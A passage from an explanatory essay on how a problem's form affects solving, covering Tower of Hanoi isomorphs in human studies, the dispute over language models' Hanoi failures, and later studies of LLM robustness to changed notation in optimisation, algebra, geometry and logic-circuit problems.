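| 4 | 3 | left | right | | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | middle | left | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | middle | right | 1 | | 3, 2 |
| 7 | 1 | left | right | | | 3, 2, 1 |

Let T(N) be the number of moves for N disks. The method moves the smaller stack twice and the largest disk once, so T(N) = 2T(N − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1. Adding 1 to both sides gives T(N) + 1 = 2(T(N − 1) + 1). Therefore T(N) + 1 starts at 2 and doubles with every extra disk, so T(N) = 2^N − 1.

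There is no shorter solution. The largest disk can move only to an empty peg, so all the smaller disks must be together on the third peg before it first moves, which takes at least T(N − 1) moves. After its last move the smaller disks are again together on another peg, and moving them to the right-hand peg takes at least T(N − 1) more. Eight disks therefore need 255 moves, ten need 1,023 and fifteen need 32,767.

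Although the solution is long, each move is easy to find. On every odd-numbered turn, the smallest disk moves to the next peg in a repeating order, which is left, right, middle if N is odd and left, middle, right if N is even. On every even-numbered turn, the solver makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, a paper on automatic problem solving, points out that one short algorithm generates all these rapidly growing solutions. It also says that untrained people find it hard to solve the puzzle with more than six disks.

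### Monsters and globes

In the 1970s, John Hayes and Herbert Simon rewrote the three-disk puzzle as stories about three monsters holding globes. The monsters and globes are small, medium and large, and each monster must end up with a globe of its own size. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) gives the rules of two versions. In Monster Move, the monsters pass globes to one another. In Monster Change, each monster keeps its globe but can change the globe's size.

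| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| A disk | A globe | A monster |
| The smallest disk | The largest globe | The largest monster |
| The peg a disk is on | The monster that holds the globe | The size of the monster's globe |
| Moving a disk | Passing a globe to another monster | Changing the size of a globe |
| Only the top disk on a peg may move | A monster with two globes may pass on only the larger | If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster's may change |
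| No disk may go onto a smaller one | No globe may go to a monster with a larger globe | No globe may take the size of a larger monster's globe |

Each of the three disks can be on any of three pegs, and the size rule fixes their order on each peg, so the puzzle has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states. Both monster versions have the same 27 states.

Suppose a game of Monster Move starts with the small monster holding the large globe, the medium monster the small globe and the large monster the medium globe. If the left, middle and right pegs stand for the small, medium and large monsters, the smallest disk is on the left peg, the largest in the middle and the medium one on the right. The shortest solution takes five moves in all three versions:

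| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest disk, left to right | Small monster passes the large globe to the large monster | Large monster's globe grows from small to large |
| Largest disk, middle to left | Medium monster passes the small globe to the small monster | Small monster's globe shrinks from medium to small |
| Smallest disk, right to left | Large monster passes the large globe to the small monster | Large monster's globe shrinks from large to small |
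| Medium disk, right to middle | Large monster passes the medium globe to the medium monster | Medium monster's globe shrinks from large to medium |
| Smallest disk, left to right | Small monster passes the large globe to the large monster | Large monster's globe grows from small to large |

Hayes and Simon found that people took about twice as long to solve Monster Change as Monster Move. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon compared more versions in 1985, and the hardest took people up to 16 times as long as the easiest, the original with disks and pegs. Every version has the same number of possible moves and the same solution length, so neither can explain these differences.

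### Why some versions are harder

The researchers' explanation is that checking whether a move is legal takes more working memory in some versions than in others. In Monster Move, a player often has to compare two globes held by the same monster, which is fairly easy. Comparing globes held by different monsters takes longer because she has to remember one while looking at the other. In Monster Change, she also has to imagine the globe at its new size before comparing it. The researchers briefly showed people single moves and asked whether they were legal. People took longer to answer when they had more to imagine.

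These delays were too small to account for the large differences in total time, but the records of people's moves suggested how a small extra load could have a large effect. People first spent a long time exploring with slow moves, and ended this phase as far from the goal as they had started. Then they solved the puzzle in about the last minute. The exploratory phase was longer in the harder versions, but the final stretch looked much the same in all of them.

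In the final stretch, the pauses between moves went long, short, long, short, short. This fits the five-move solution above, in which the player clears the way for the largest disk and moves it, does the same for the medium disk, and then puts the smallest disk in place. She seems to plan two moves during each long pause. On this account, the rules take up so much memory at first that she can't plan even two moves ahead. With practice she learns the rules well enough to free some memory, and then she solves the puzzle almost at once.

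Kotovsky and Kushmerick built a computer model with a working memory of about five items. The two main rules take up three and four items in Monster Move, and four and five in Monster Change. In Monster Change, the rule about a globe's new size can therefore fill the memory before the model has represented any globes. Each time the model breaks a rule, it may store that rule as a single chunk, which frees space for planning. Kotovsky and Kushmerick based these numbers partly on data from the same line of experiments, so a good fit to people's behaviour is weaker support for the model than a successful prediction about a new puzzle would be. They also mention a rival account by the psychologist John Anderson, which depends on how much effort planning takes compared with simply moving closer to the goal, and doesn't assume that planning is nearly impossible.

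The way people make their moves also affects how long they take. *Thinking With a Mouse* reports an experiment in which people who could manipulate Monster Change directly on a screen solved it in half the time of those using paper and pencil. The story and the rules were the same, so the difference comes from how people saw the position and answered.

People also don't easily carry a method over to a new story. In *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000), practice on a move version gave people no advantage on their first attempt at a change version, and the benefit appeared only by the third. A tester who gave them the change version once would have concluded that they had learned nothing useful.

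### Full lists of moves

Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on the original puzzle in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They chose it because they could make it harder by adding disks without changing the rules. Their prompt stated the rules, gave a worked solution for three disks, and asked for the complete list of moves, specifying the disk and the pegs it moved from and to each time. A simulator checked the list. The solution did not have to be the shortest, but a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

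Most of the experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without its thinking mode, and two DeepSeek models, the reasoning model R1 and the ordinary V3. Each model had up to 64,000 tokens and tried each puzzle size 25 times. Claude with thinking was nearly perfect with five disks, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks and eventually reached zero. Their reasoning grew longer as the puzzles got harder, then got shorter near the point where accuracy collapsed, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

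Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution method in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve, which surprised them because following a method should take less work than finding one. The result is less surprising if the models already knew the method, which appears in many textbooks, and were failing to carry it out. To address this possibility, the researchers repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which two rows of pieces change places, and again found no meaningful improvement. Trouble with execution is therefore the more likely explanation for both puzzles.

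Accuracy can collapse suddenly without a sudden change in how the model works. If a model has a 1% chance of getting each move wrong, regardless of the number of disks, it will produce a perfect list of moves 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and less than 1% with nine, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. A constant error rate per move that gives 18% success with eight disks gives about 3% with nine, so 25 attempts could easily all fail.

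Other results don't fit a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but made its first error before move 50 with twelve. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest solution for twelve disks are exactly the full shortest solution for ten. If Claude was following the shortest solution, it failed on moves it had managed in the smaller puzzle. Some of this could be chance, but it may also have approached the puzzle differently when the prompt mentioned twelve disks.

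### A program instead of a list

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the test did not separate a model's reasoning from the length of the answer it had to write. He asked several models to write a function in the programming language Lua that would print the moves for 15 disks. He reported very high accuracy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, with answers of under 5,000 tokens. At about ten tokens per move, the full list of moves would have taken some 330,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 Shojaee and colleagues allowed.

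The experiment was very small. Lawsen gave no percentages or trial counts, and he wrote in a footnote that his budget did not allow enough trials for a strong statistical result. The paper credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.

Lawsen later corrected an important part of the argument. His first version assumed that a model must write out the whole list of moves again at each step of its reasoning, which would make the output too long at about seven or eight disks, where the collapse occurred. After readers objected that models don't do this, he recalculated with the list written once, at ten tokens per move. On that basis, an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600 tokens. A 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 and fits within the limit, but a 13-disk solution does not. Lawsen therefore accepts in the revised paper that most models collapsed well before they reached the token limit.

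Lawsen suggested instead that models stop early because they treat the answer as too long. He cited an informal replication on Twitter in which a model broke off with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Stopping early probably explains some failures, and *Lost in Context* (2026) has since used Tower of Hanoi prompts to study similar behaviour under the name "context anxiety". But it can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for errors in the moves a model has already listed. Shojaee and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper that with eight disks the first error typically came at around move 40 of 255.

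They also tested whether random choices between possible next tokens caused the errors. When DeepSeek-R1 always chose the most probable token, its performance still collapsed at eight disks and was slightly worse than with random sampling. So the randomness did not cause the errors, although a model can make occasional mistakes without it.

Lawsen's criticism of the other puzzles was stronger. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless his own agent is also present. Shojaee and colleagues included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and counted every answer as a failure. They later dropped those puzzles, but pointed out that the models had mostly failed starting at three pairs, where a solution exists. In Blocks World, where the solver rearranges stacks of blocks, the prompt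 required the fewest possible moves, but the simulator accepted any valid solution. A model that followed the instructions was therefore attempting a much harder task than the one the researchers graded.

### One move at a time

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested whether long answers cause the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each new prompt started from the resulting position, and a trial ended when the model solved the puzzle or made a mistake. In ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model that took turns and could see each other's latest moves did worse, and began to struggle at four disks. They usually followed the rules but moved disks back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

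In River Crossing, by contrast, the same model solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, so a puzzle's size can be a poor measure of its difficulty.

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 for one move at a time. The models moved each disk by calling a tool, which blocked illegal moves and returned the new position, and they could see all their earlier moves. They began to fail at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once, and they often looped. With eight disks, when a model returned to an earlier position, it repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40% of the time.

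This is almost the opposite of the result in *Thinking With a Mouse*, where seeing and manipulating the position helped people. People also start with many moves that get them no closer to the goal, but they learn the rules as they go and then finish quickly. Kotovsky and Kushmerick gave their computer model a separate memory for recent moves to stop it from looping, but the language models looped even with the full record of their moves in context.

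The two studies are good evidence that answer length was not the only problem, but their interactive tests also changed the task and may have added a new difficulty. A model that writes the full list can follow a familiar pattern from the beginning, and may even have seen the list for a small puzzle in its training data. When it is given a position from the middle instead, it has to work out how far the solution has progressed before it can choose a move. Su and colleagues recognise that the one-pass format may favour models that have memorised solutions. The experiments were also small. Su and colleagues ran each test once and did not try the reasoning versions of their models in the interactive format.

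*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a more successful way of splitting up the puzzle. The prompt gives the model its previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. If the smallest disk has just moved, the model makes the only legal move with another disk. Otherwise, it moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise. With this method, the model solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes just over a million moves, without an error. Because the prompt supplies the rule and the previous move, the model doesn't have to work out how far through the solution it is.

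A sample response shows that a model can still go wrong on a single step. The model had just moved disk 1 onto disk 2, and the only legal move with another disk was to put disk 3 on disk 8. It had the correct rule but misapplied it because it misread the position. It overlooked disk 1, treated disk 2 as free to move, and concluded that the instruction was ambiguous because it counted several moves as legal.

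### Tests of newer models

Newer models than those in the 2025 dispute show the same general pattern. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, one of which was the Tower of Hanoi. They report high accuracy on easy versions and abrupt declines, often of more than 50%, beyond a level of difficulty that depended on the puzzle. This overall result does not show how many disks each model can manage.

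Utsho and colleagues argue that a model using a real algorithm should get worse gradually, while an abrupt collapse suggests pattern matching. Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi undermines this argument. They estimate that a model that gets each move right with probability p has a p^(2^n − 1) chance of solving an n-disk puzzle perfectly, which falls very quickly as disks are added even if p stays the same. A person who used the correct method but occasionally slipped would produce the same kind of curve.

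Other work from 2026 tests parts of the task separately. In *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), the prompt describes a puzzle with ten disks, explains how to find each move, and asks for the first 30. To find which disk moves, the model writes the move number in binary and counts places from the right until it reaches a 1. Move 6, for example, is 110 in binary, so the second-smallest disk moves, as in the table for three disks. The prompt also labels the disks out of order, such as 7 for the second smallest, which makes it harder to recite a memorised list. The answer is short, and only the five smallest disks move in it. *LEAD* (2026) asks the model for just one step from a position in the middle of the puzzle.

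### Does a program show the same ability?

A program and a correct list of moves are evidence of different abilities. To write the program, a model has to know the recursive method and express it in code. It doesn't have to keep track of the disks, because the computer does that when it runs the program, and the same program works for three disks or 15. To write the list, the model has to apply the method thousands of times without an error. It may know the method and still fail, just as someone who knows long multiplication may make a mistake when multiplying two 50-digit numbers by hand.

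An answer can therefore fail because the model does not know the method, because it makes a mistake while carrying it out, or because the answer is too long. The tests differ in which of these they leave to the model:

| Test | Where the method comes from | Where the current position comes from | What each reply contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues, main test | The model | The model keeps track | The full list |
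| Shojaee and colleagues, method given | The prompt | The model keeps track | The full list |
| Lawsen | The model | The model does not need it | A short program |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | The model | Each new prompt | A few moves |
| Su and colleagues | The model | The tool | One move |
| *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* | The prompt | The prompt | One move |
| *A model of errors in transformers* | The prompt | The model keeps track | 30 moves |

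Lawsen is right that it was unfair to demand a full list of moves within 64,000 tokens for puzzles with 13 or more disks, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes from their experiment. At eight disks, the list fits easily and the errors come early, so the models fail mainly at execution. Lawsen's result is consistent with this, because a model can write the correct program and still be unable to follow it by hand for 255 moves. Shojaee and colleagues have good evidence that the models executed the method unreliably, but much less evidence that the models didn't understand it.

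The two papers disagree partly about which ability counts as reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues compare using code to a student in a maths exam who complains about integrating by hand because software could do it. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. The comparison supports banning tools when the aim is to measure step-by-step work. But in the Tower of Hanoi, a program is better evidence of understanding the method than a list of moves, since writing out the list is mostly repetition. Shojaee and colleagues also doubt that a model that can't follow steps reliably could write complex code. The models Lawsen tested did write correct code for a puzzle that similar models could not carry out step by step, although this program is short and very well known.

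The main weakness of Lawsen's test as evidence of understanding is that the program is so well known that a model could reproduce it from memory without being able to adapt it. A better test would be to ask for a program that solves Monster Change from any starting position. The model would have to map the largest monster to the smallest disk, and it could not copy the usual program, which assumes that all the disks start in one stack. The answer would still be short, so a failure would reflect the model's grasp of the method more than its ability to write thousands of moves without error.

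## Textbook problems in unfamiliar form

Someone who can solve the Tower of Hanoi may struggle with Monster Change because she doesn't notice it is the same puzzle. Physics students have a similar difficulty when they know the laws of mechanics but can't tell which one to use on a problem. Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser studied how people make this choice in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981).

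Eight doctoral students in physics (the experts) and eight undergraduates who had just taken a mechanics course (the novices) each sorted cards with 24 mechanics problems from a standard textbook. They put problems they would solve in a similar way into the same pile, without solving them. Both groups made eight or nine piles on average, but novices grouped problems by visible objects, such as springs or inclined planes, while experts grouped them by physical principle, such as conservation of energy.

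Three simple problems show the difference:

- A block slides from rest down a smooth ramp of height h. How fast is it moving at the bottom?
- A spring, compressed by a distance x, pushes a block across a smooth table. How fast does the block leave the spring?
- A block rests on a rough ramp. How much friction holds it there?

A novice would tend to group the two ramp problems together. An expert would group the first problem with the second, because in both, stored energy turns into motion. For a block of mass m, the equations are mgh = ½mv² and ½kx² = ½mv², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, k the stiffness of the spring and v the block's speed. The third problem is about balancing forces, so it belongs in a different group.

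A solver's organising principle is the idea that groups the problems and suggests a method. In later parts of the study, Chi and colleagues asked a few people which features of a problem had suggested their approach. Novices mostly mentioned objects and words in the text, while experts often mentioned things they had to infer, such as whether the problem compared the states before and after an event. This is evidence about the kind of problem people took each card to be, but the samples were small and the sorting task did not test whether the principle helped anyone reach an answer.

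Nobody seems to have repeated the card sort with language models in a way that allows a direct comparison. In the closest work, *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs* (2024), Didolkar and colleagues had GPT-4 label maths problems by the skill they needed and group similar labels together. Models solved more new problems when shown worked examples with a matching label, so the labels contained useful information about method. But the researchers told GPT-4 to label by skill, whereas Chi's participants were free to sort by pulleys and springs.

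A direct repeat would also be hard to interpret, because the 1981 study is famous and a model may have learned from its training text how experts are supposed to sort problems. A more informative test is to change the form of a problem and see whether the model can still solve it.

### Everyday and inverted versions

Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025), in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, did this with three classic optimisation problems. Graph colouring is the problem of colouring the points of a network with as few colours as possible so that connected points differ. The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. All three are NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. The main test used small cases, with four to nine points or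 cities, or up to 24 items. The researchers generated them at random, so a model was unlikely to have memorised the answers.

They presented each case in its textbook form, in three everyday settings, and with its rules inverted. The table shows a small graph-colouring problem in all three forms:

| Form | The problem | What the solver must do |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | Four nodes, with 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4 connected | Use as few colours as possible, with no two connected nodes the same colour |
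| Everyday | Four students, with 1 and 3, 1 and 4, and 2 and 4 friends | Form as few groups as possible, with no two friends in the same group |
| Inverted | Four nodes, with 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4 connected | Use as few colours as possible, with no two *unconnected* nodes the same colour |

Each time, the answer is to group 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. This grouping still works in the inverted version because that network connects exactly the pairs that the original leaves unconnected. In the inverted knapsack problem, the solver must take at least a certain weight while keeping the value as low as possible, and the best choice is the items that the best solution to the original leaves behind.

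Duchnowski and colleagues used four prompting methods. "Example" gives the model one solved problem with only the answer, "worked example" also includes the reasoning, and "steps" asks the model to think step by step. In "code", the model writes a program that describes the problem to a separate optimiser, which finds the solution. Each cell gives the percentage of cases solved optimally in textbook, everyday and inverted form, in that order. The everyday figure is an average over the three settings.

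| Problem and method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring, example | 42 / 36 / 3 | 9 / 3 / 14 | 17 / 14 / 1 |
| Colouring, steps | 61 / 54 / 1 | 39 / 21 / 0 | 35 / 51 / 13 |
| Colouring, worked example | 60 / 55 / 1 | 52 / 32 / 0 | 55 / 53 / 11 |
| Colouring, code | 56 / 12 / 15 | 14 / 35 / 7 | 12 / 18 / 10 |
| Knapsack, example | 23 / 21 / 27 | 15 / 14 / 8 | 14 / 8 / 9 |
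| Knapsack, steps | 48 / 46 / 51 | 37 / 32 / 35 | 29 / 25 / 28 |
| Knapsack, worked example | 50 / 48 / 45 | 37 / 33 / 11 | 37 / 35 / 13 |
| Knapsack, code | 89 / 82 / 89 | 51 / 50 / 57 | 45 / 38 / 34 |
| Salesman, example | 35 / 26 / 14 | 29 / 15 / 5 | 27 / 14 / 4 |
| Salesman, steps | 31 / 30 / 17 | 25 / 20 / 14 | 27 / 12 / 9 |
| Salesman, worked example | 37 / 28 / 28 | 25 / 17 / 10 | 27 / 22 / 5 |
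| Salesman, code | 86 / 49 / 75 | 15 / 4 / 5 | 13 / 18 / 7 |

Duchnowski and colleagues conclude that these models depend heavily on problems they have seen in training. The results on the everyday versions support that conclusion only modestly. Scores were lower than for the textbook version in 32 of the 36 combinations, but when the models worked out the answer themselves, the median drop was only 5.5 points. The largest drops came when GPT-4o wrote code, from 56% to 12% on colouring and from 86% to 49% on the salesman problem. The optimiser searched for the solution in those cases, so GPT-4o must have had trouble turning the everyday description into a correct program. On colouring, however, Llama wrote more correct programs for the everyday versions than for the textbook one.

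Inverting the rules lowered scores more, especially in graph colouring, where GPT-4o's score fell from about 60% to 1%. But the inverted version also takes more work to solve. The textbook version lists the pairs that must differ, while the inverted version lists the pairs that *may* match, so the solver has to work out which pairs are missing. This resembles the extra comparison in Monster Change, which made an equivalent puzzle harder for people. The inverted knapsack problem needs no such step, and GPT-4o did about as well on it as on the original.

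The size of the drop also depends on the prompt. On the inverted knapsack problem, Llama dropped from 37% to 11% when given a worked example, but from 37% to 35% when simply asked to think step by step. Two testers who each used only one of these prompts would reach very different conclusions about how well Llama handles inverted rules.

### Recognising the problem is not enough

Duchnowski and colleagues also tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B in its thinking mode. The cells again give textbook, everyday and inverted scores:

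| Problem | R1, direct | R1, code | Qwen3 thinking, direct | Qwen3 thinking, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring | 100 / 97 / 38 | 91 / 97 / 51 | 77 / 78 / 35 | 76 / 79 / 75 |
| Knapsack | 63 / 62 / 67 | 98 / 99 / 99 | 29 / 27 / 28 | 87 / 79 / 81 |
| Salesman | 35 / 23 / 28 | 82 / 76 / 71 | 15 / 14 / 17 | 56 / 44 / 56 |

The everyday settings made little difference to these models on colouring and knapsack problems. R1 named the underlying problem in its written reasoning about 70% of the time, which suggests that it often recognised the problem despite the setting. This is the study's closest parallel to the way experts sort problems by principle. But recognising the problem did not guarantee a solution. The researchers read 100 of R1's failed direct answers, and in 93 of them R1 had reached its token limit before settling on an answer, often after trying one candidate solution after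 another and rechecking each step.

Telling the other models which textbook problem theirs resembled did not usually close the gap either. This makes it less likely that they failed mainly because they didn't recognise the problem. As in the Tower of Hanoi experiments, a model may identify the problem correctly and still fail to carry out the method.

The textbook form is not always the easiest. In a second set of cases, Duchnowski and colleagues selected ones that simple greedy rules fail to solve. For the knapsack problem, the greedy rule takes the items with the most value per unit of weight for as long as they fit. With a worked example, GPT-4o solved 15% of these harder knapsack cases in textbook form and 39% in inverted form. The selection may explain this difference if GPT-4o tends to follow the usual greedy rule, because the researchers did not check whether a similar rule would also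 fail on the inverted versions.

The researchers did not test people, so it is unknown whether people would find the inverted versions as difficult. They also note that even their everyday problems are much tidier than real ones. For example, someone planning a trip to Paris does not usually start with a numerical satisfaction score for every museum.

### Stories, equations and the order of facts

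*The Real Story Behind Story Problems* (Koedinger and Nathan, 2004) found that high-school students solved simple algebra problems more often when the problems were presented as stories than as equations. Many students solved the story problems with informal methods, such as working backwards or trying values, which do not require reading algebraic notation. Unfamiliar notation can therefore make a problem harder for people even when it removes all irrelevant detail.

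In July 2026, Nath, Graf and colleagues gave language models a similar test in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*. They took 85 algebra problems that the psychologist Richard Mayer had collected in 1981 and wrote each as a story, an equation and a description of the equation in words. They asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either for the answer alone or for a Python program to compute it.

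One of their problems describes a man who takes a bus out of town at 20 miles per hour and walks back at 3 miles per hour, which takes six hours in total. The equation is x(1/20 + 1/3) = 6. The terms in brackets are the hours needed to travel one mile by bus and one mile on foot, so x is the distance out of town, about 15.7 miles. But the story asks how far the man went, which could also mean the whole trip of about 31.3 miles. A model that answers 31.3 may have understood the story, so the story and the equation are not quite equivalent.

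Nath and colleagues found that models often got one version of a problem right and another wrong, although they describe the average differences between forms as modest. Asking for a program did not reliably make the models more consistent, and it widened the gap between forms for Llama 3.3. Averaged over the models, switching from answers to programs had a small effect, between 0.03 and 0.07 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The effect was statistically significant for stories and equations but not for the word descriptions.

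The programs helped separate three kinds of failure: breaking the required format, crashing, and running without error but computing the wrong number. Most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures were format errors, because it added material the instructions had forbidden. Marking such a reply wrong is fair if the test measures format compliance, but it gives little information about the model's ability at algebra.

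The order of the information also matters, even when the notation stays the same. In *The Curse of Verbalization*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) rewrote maths problems to present the facts in the order a correct solution uses them. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved more of the rewritten problems, while DeepSeek-R1 benefited less consistently. Reversing the order reduced performance much less than matching it improved performance, and in some tests caused no reduction. Zhou and colleagues took the order from correct solutions, so the rewritten problems also hinted at the solution plan, much as printing the magic square would in number scrabble.

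### Geometry in three forms

A geometry problem can also come in several notations. For example, one might ask for the area of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 units long. The Euclidean form gives these lengths, and the area is ½ × 5 × 12 = 30. The coordinate form gives the corners as A = (0, 0), B = (5, 0) and C = (0, 12). The vector form gives the vectors from A to B and from A to C, and the area is half the length of their cross product. A solver who notices the right angle can calculate ½ × 5 × 12 in every form, but one who uses the standard vector method has more steps to get right.

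Jawandhia, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry*, wrote 158 problems from Indian school textbooks in all three forms and gave them to 11 models. Most models did best with Euclidean problems and worst with vectors. The largest gap was 14 points. The difference between Euclidean and vector scores was statistically significant for six of the 11. The difference was small for GPT-5.1, which solved 54% of the Euclidean problems and 50% of the vector ones.

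The researchers suggest that vector problems lead to longer calculations, and they found that models often wrote the right formula and then made a sign error. They also think the models' training data may have included fewer vector problems, but they could not check this.

To see whether the notation itself was the obstacle, they asked six of the models to rewrite coordinate and vector problems in Euclidean form before solving them. The table gives the percentage solved in Euclidean, coordinate and vector form:

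| Model | Solved directly | Converted first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 / 53 / 46 | 94 / 96 / 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 / 56 / 45 | 95 / 96 / 97 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 45 / 44 / 35 | 91 / 90 / 88 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77 / 78 / 72 | 87 / 89 / 86 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32 / 21 / 23 | 77 / 83 / 78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 / 14 / 13 | 23 / 13 / 16 |

Jawandhia and colleagues conclude that the stronger models could solve the problems all along and had been held back by the notation. The first claim is well supported, except for Llama, but the second is not, because scores on the Euclidean problems, which needed no conversion, rose almost as much. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gained 34 points on them. The new procedure gave the models two passes at each problem instead of one, which may have helped regardless of the notation. In a fairer control, the models would restate each problem in its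 original form and then solve it. Any further gain from converting the problems to Euclidean form could then be attributed to the conversion.

The way Jawandhia and colleagues measured consistency also has a problem. A model that gets all three versions of a problem right has given the same answer three times, so the share of problems with matching answers can't be lower than the share with three correct answers, as they prove themselves. Yet after conversion, Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct on all three versions of 92% of the problems and gave matching answers on only 74%. This may be because the marking treated 1/2 and 0.5 as equally correct while the consistency check treated them as different answers. The accuracy figures may still be sound, but the consistency figures after conversion are unreliable.

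### Fifteen notations for a logic circuit

The largest differences between notations come from Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*. They generated random logic circuits, which combine inputs of 0 or 1 through gates. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. They described each circuit in 15 notations and asked how many outputs would change if one input were flipped.

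Yang and colleagues argue that a notation activates a particular "schema" in the model, by which they mean a pattern of relevant knowledge and the connections within it. They measured attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens as it processes a new one. Their activation index is higher when attention is concentrated on the important parts of the circuit. Their organisation index is higher when the pattern of attention stays similar from one layer of the network to the next. The table shows nine of the 15 notations, with both indices for Qwen3-32B:

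| Notation | Qwen3-32B | GPT-5-chat | Activation | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expression | 100% | 100% | 0.370 | 0.407 |
| Netlist | 93% | 100% | 0.411 | 0.381 |
| English | 89% | 100% | 0.348 | 0.364 |
| Compact gate notation | 84% | 85% | 0.412 | 0.358 |
| Dataflow | 45% | 85% | 0.360 | 0.368 |
| Connection matrix | 28% | 33% | 0.247 | 0.379 |
| Partial truth table | 21% | 21% | 0.392 | 0.391 |
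| Petri net | 14% | 21% | 0.111 | 0.337 |
| Signal trace | 13% | 20% | 0.331 | 0.369 |

The comparison assumes that all the notations contain the same information, but the published examples show that some do not. The signal trace gives the values entering each gate without saying which wires they come from. A solver can't follow the effect of flipping an input, so the low scores on this notation are unsurprising. The compact notation uses the letter N for NOT, NAND and NOR gates, so a two-input gate marked N could be either NAND or NOR, which behave differently.

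A solver given the Boolean expression, by contrast, has fewer steps to work out. In the published example, the question is what happens when input 3 flips. The expression for one output contains "input 3 or not input 3", which is always true, so that output can't change. A reader of the netlist, which lists the gates and their connections, has to trace two gates to see this. The expression also leaves out four gates that affect neither output.

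The netlist and the dataflow notation are a better comparison, since both give every gate and its inputs. Qwen3-32B solved 93% of the problems as netlists and 45% in dataflow notation, while GPT-5-chat solved 100% and 85%. This is good evidence that notation affects performance, and that it affects some models more than others.

The evidence for schemas is much weaker. Qwen3-32B scored 21% with the partial truth table and 89% with English, although both indices were higher for the truth table. Over all 15 notations, the correlation with accuracy is about 0.54 for the activation index and 0.19 for the organisation index. Without the matrix and the Petri net, the correlation for the activation index falls to about 0.28. Yang and colleagues call the indices exploratory proxies.

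They also averaged the model's internal activations over each problem and found that the averages fell into 15 clear clusters, one for each notation. The clusters were already there at layer 0, where the model has only turned the tokens into numbers. Texts in different notations contain different tokens, so they would form clusters even if the model later represented every circuit in the same way. The clusters therefore don't show that the model sorts problems by their surface features, as a novice would.

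A better test would start with notations that really are equivalent. Researchers could train a classifier to read a particular gate's value from the model's activations on netlist problems, then test it on dataflow problems. If it still worked, the model would probably be storing that value in a similar way for both. Researchers could then replace activations from a dataflow run with those from the corresponding netlist run. If the dataflow answers improved, that would be direct evidence that the notation had affected the model's internal representation of the circuit.

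### The Einstellung effect

A familiar form usually helps a solver, but it can also suggest a method when a better one is available. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with problems about measuring water. In one, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the solver has to measure out 100. She can fill B, then use it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units in B.

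Luchins gave people several problems that needed the same method, then gave them jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and asked them to measure out 20. The practised method works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but 23 − 3 is much simpler. Most people who had practised used the long method, while people who hadn't usually found the short one.

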